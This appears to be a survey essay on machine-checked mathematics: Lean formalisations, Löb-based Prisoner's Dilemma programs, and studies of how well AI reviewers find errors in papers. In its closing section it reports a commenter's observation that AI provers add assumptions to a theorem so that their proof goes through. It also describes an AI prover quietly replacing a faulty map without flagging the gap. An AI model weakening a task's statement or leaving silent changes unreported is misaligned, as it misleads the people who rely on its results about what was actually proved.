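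An AI system exposed this mistake by proving the statement false. If the problem had asked for a proof that f(1/2) is rational, Lean would have accepted a proof that 0 is rational, and the mistake might have gone unnoticed. *Maestro* (2026), which describes the AI system, lists 22 formal benchmark problems that the system proved false. Most were false because of mistakes in the formal version, but one came from a research paper whose own statement was wrong.

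### Mistakes found by formalising a paper

In *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture*, Tan (2026) formalised the main results of a number theory paper by Hölzl, Kleine and Stephan. Tan worked without language models, found many errors and omissions in the original proofs, and corrected them all in the Lean version.

Several independent AI reviews missed some proof gaps in a draft of the algebra paper *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026). Its author then asked the language model GPT-5.6-Sol to formalise the paper in Lean. The formalisation began on 31 July and exposed the gaps the next day, and the model repaired them. On 9 August, a comparison with the manuscript showed that two parts of the formal main theorem relied on assumptions that weren't in the paper. The model removed these assumptions by the following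 day. Lean had accepted the earlier version because a theorem with extra assumptions can still be correct.

An AI prover can also repair a mistake without anybody noticing. For *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026), ChatGPT drafted a proof that needed a map sending different inputs to different outputs, but the map it chose didn't do this. Aristotle, an AI prover, replaced the map with one that worked and finished a valid Lean proof of the whole paper. The mathematicians discovered the gap only afterwards, and they learned of the replacement by translating the Lean proof back into ordinary language. Matolcsi and Gelb had similarly supplied the missing assumption in Proposition 12 without mentioning it.

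### Programs that cooperate by proving things

The most thoroughly formalised part of agent foundations is about programs that read each other's source code and play the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A program called DupocBot looks for a proof, at most k symbols long, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

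Two copies of DupocBot cooperate when k is large enough because of Löb's theorem. If a formal system can prove "if this sentence is provable, then it is true", the theorem says it can also prove the sentence itself. If the sentence "DupocBot cooperates with its copy" has a short enough proof, DupocBot will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the sentence true. By a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, the sentence therefore has such a proof. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, explains the same result for a similar program called FairBot.

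The 2016 preprint *Löb's Theorem* formalised the theorem in Agda, another proof checker, and defined FairBot there. The shortest proof takes 12 lines, but it shows only that adding Löb's theorem as a rule to a very simple language causes no contradiction. Someone reading only the code could easily think it proved more. The preprint also contains longer proofs from weaker assumptions. Its main text leaves FairBot's cooperation with itself as an exercise, though an appendix proves it for a simpler encoding.

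*Proving Your Way to Cooperation* covers nine programs in Lean, with handwritten proofs of how each of the 45 possible pairs plays. An AI pipeline later re-proved 40 of those results without help.

The largest formalisation, in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026), has about 159,000 lines of Lean, most of them written by language models over two months. A reader who trusts Lean and the logic library that the formalisation builds on needs to check only ten definitions and the statements of the theorems. Of the 78 pairs in the main table, 69 have a proved outcome. The other nine depend on an open problem about how many symbols a formal system needs to prove that it has no short contradictions.

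About 96,000 of the lines prove one technical fact. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) had assumed that a system can verify a proof of length ℓ with another proof whose length is proportional to ℓ. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker limit, a polynomial of degree 16 in ℓ, and showed that it was enough for the theorem about cooperation.

### A false example that lasted four years

Duclaux and colleagues also refuted the 2022 paper's claim that a program called DIMCID cooperates with a program that always cooperates. DIMCID, short for "defect if my cooperation implies your defection", looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, you defect" and defects if it finds one. The claim seems obvious because the opponent never defects.

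But an "if" sentence is also true when its first half is false. Any proof that DIMCID defects can therefore be turned into a proof of "if I cooperate, you defect", and finding that proof makes DIMCID defect. By Löb's theorem, DIMCID defects against every program once its search is long enough. The false claim went uncorrected for about four years. The correct result also settled an open question from the same paper, because it implies that DupocBot and DIMCID defect against each other.

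The printed proof of the correction has a small gap. It relies on the claim that if "DIMCID defects" has a proof of at most k symbols, then so does "if I cooperate, you defect". But turning the first proof into the second takes extra symbols. If k is 1,000 and the first proof uses all 1,000, the second may be too long for DIMCID to find. The argument works if it starts with proofs of at most k/2 symbols, which leaves enough room when k is large. The theorem still holds because Lean accepted a proof of it, but Lean never checked the printed proof.

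Another result shows why someone still has to compare a formal theorem with the original question. CupodBot is DupocBot with the two actions swapped, so it cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects. Critch, Dennis and Russell had left open what happens when the two programs play each other. Duclaux and colleagues observed that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The swap also turns each program into the other, so they must take opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

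The argument needs a proof system that treats the two actions alike, and Duclaux and colleagues designed theirs that way. They included one axiom in both orders so that swapping the actions would never change a proof's length. The 2022 paper didn't specify a proof system. Lean can confirm the answer for Duclaux and colleagues' system, but it can't determine how much of the original question that answer settles.

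### Natural latents, and two theories without a formal version

Lorell's Lean proof replaced the natural latents theorem that had depended on resampling. According to the comments under *Redux*, others have since used Lean to lower its constant from 1,771 to below 7. A computer calculation outside Lean has shown that the constant must be greater than 2.

A reader then used GPT-5.6 to prove a version for any number of observables. The reader had checked the formal statements and was happy with them, but while answering a question about the error measure, noticed that the theorem covered a weaker kind of latent than intended. It covered latents that can be recovered from all the observables except one, rather than from any single observable.

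These conditions are the same with two observables but differ with three. For example, the first two observables could be independent random numbers and the third their sum. Any two of them determine all three, but one alone does not. The reader later added proofs for the intended kind.

Nobody appears to have published a computer-checked version of logical induction or infra-Bayesianism. Formalising them would probably expose several of the faults described earlier. In Proposition 12, the step from average regret to regret under one law divides by that law's weight. Lean's library theorem for this step requires a proof that the weight is positive, which the 2020 statement doesn't provide. Gelb's proof assumes that a policy's regret has a limit, and Lean would require a proof of that too.

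The gap in logical induction's existence proof might be harder to expose. The proof takes the minimum of a set that can be empty. Lean's library has a minimum function that requires a proof that the set isn't empty, but it also has a related function for real numbers that returns 0 for an empty set, just as Lean gives the value 0 to an infinite sum that doesn't converge. Whether someone formalizing the proof noticed the gap could depend on which function they chose.

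### How well do AI reviewers find errors?

Language models can also read a paper and report mistakes without formalising anything. This takes much less work, but it doesn't guarantee that the result is correct. Several studies have tested models on papers with known errors:

- The survey *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) describes an early test by Liu and Shah, who put one technical error into each of 13 computer science papers. With so few papers, the true detection rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 25% to 80%.
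- *FLAWS* (2025) used models to insert errors into papers. An extension to fields other than machine learning had 115 errors, and each model could name up to ten suspicious passages per paper.
- *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two openly available models on 145 errors, first with an ordinary request for a review and then with instructions to verify the paper.
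- Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested leading models and two commercial review tools.

| Study | Errors | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and Shah | 13 | 54% |
| *FLAWS*, extension | 115 | Below 50% for every model |
| *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* | 145 | 12%, or 22% with instructions to verify |
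| Litvak | 100 | 30% to 71%, depending on the system |

The medical referees in the trials with planted errors found between 25% and 33% of them. The best system in Litvak's test did much better, but the papers and errors were different, so the figures don't show that it would beat a referee on the same paper.

Litvak's systems often missed different errors, so together they found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. If this pattern carries over to mathematics, AI reviewers may be worst at finding missing assumptions. But a theorem is easier to test than a psychology paper, because a counterexample can show that a condition is missing.

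*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) measured false alarms, which Litvak did not, by giving models papers without planted errors and asking a panel to judge the problems they reported. The panel rejected as clearly false 30% of the mathematical complaints about astrophysics papers, 67% of those about machine learning papers, and 3% of general complaints. At the machine learning rate, an author who received 30 mathematical complaints would waste time on about 20 false ones.

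More detailed instructions didn't reliably help. On the machine learning papers, they reduced GPT-5.5's complaints from 131 to 69 and its false alarms from 12 to 9, so the share of complaints that were false alarms rose from 9% to 13%.

These rates matter for large surveys of published work. *To Err Is Human* (2025) ran an AI checker on 2,500 published AI papers and reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, most often in mathematics and formulas. Half the false alarms in the other study were also in mathematics, so the count of mathematical mistakes needs the most caution.

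### Trials at conferences

People submitting papers to the 2026 Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) could get feedback from a version of Google's Gemini built to check mathematics. Woodruff wrote in *An Experimental Program for AI-Powered Feedback at STOC* that taking part was optional and that the programme committee wouldn't see the feedback. Authors could fix a false lemma before a referee saw it, but the errors stayed out of the public record.

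Simple errors, inconsistent variables and subtle logical gaps slow researchers down, according to Google Research's *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists*. The wrong symbols in Gelb's lemmas are a good example of inconsistent variables.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) then ran a similar trial. According to ICML, 94% of participants at STOC found the feedback helpful, and 85% said it made their papers clearer. These figures measure authors' satisfaction, not how many errors the tool found or missed. Authors who chose to take part may also have viewed AI more favourably than those who didn't. ICML wrote in its retrospective that the feedback had let authors fix theoretical gaps before peer review.

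### Which faults still need a human explainer?

Human explainers are becoming less necessary for finding false theorems and proof gaps. By late 2026, language models were writing machine-checked proofs of new research results, some tens of thousands of lines long. A false theorem has no such proof. But to find out whether the original proof was right, people still have to compare it with the formal one, as the mathematicians working on the Erdős problem did.

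Missing assumptions need more human attention, because a model can add a condition to make its task easier. A commenter on *Redux* had seen AI systems do this. Checking for added conditions is much easier than checking a proof, since a person only has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the original. The commenter had written a formal statement of the natural latents conjecture without AI, and linked Lorell's proof to it to make sure the two agreed.

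A proof checker can't detect overstated readings, because they are in the prose. AI reviewers can detect some of them. The same 2025 survey cites an experiment by Tyser and colleagues in which models' review scores responded to exaggerated claims. Under Lorell's post, Claude Opus 5 noticed that an update announced a constant of 698 while the main theorems in the code still had 1,771. But Matolcsi's objection about the hot stove depended on asking what an agent would do if the theorem were all we knew about the agent. None of these studies tested whether a model can find a problem like that.

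Unclear steps may even become more common, because people can now publish a proof that nobody has read. Lorell hadn't studied the details of the Lean proof carefully and didn't know why the problem was so difficult. One reader promised to take as long as necessary to understand the proof if somebody could reduce the constant to a small number. The people who got the constant below 7 have rewritten the argument as a single proof and published an outline with the code.
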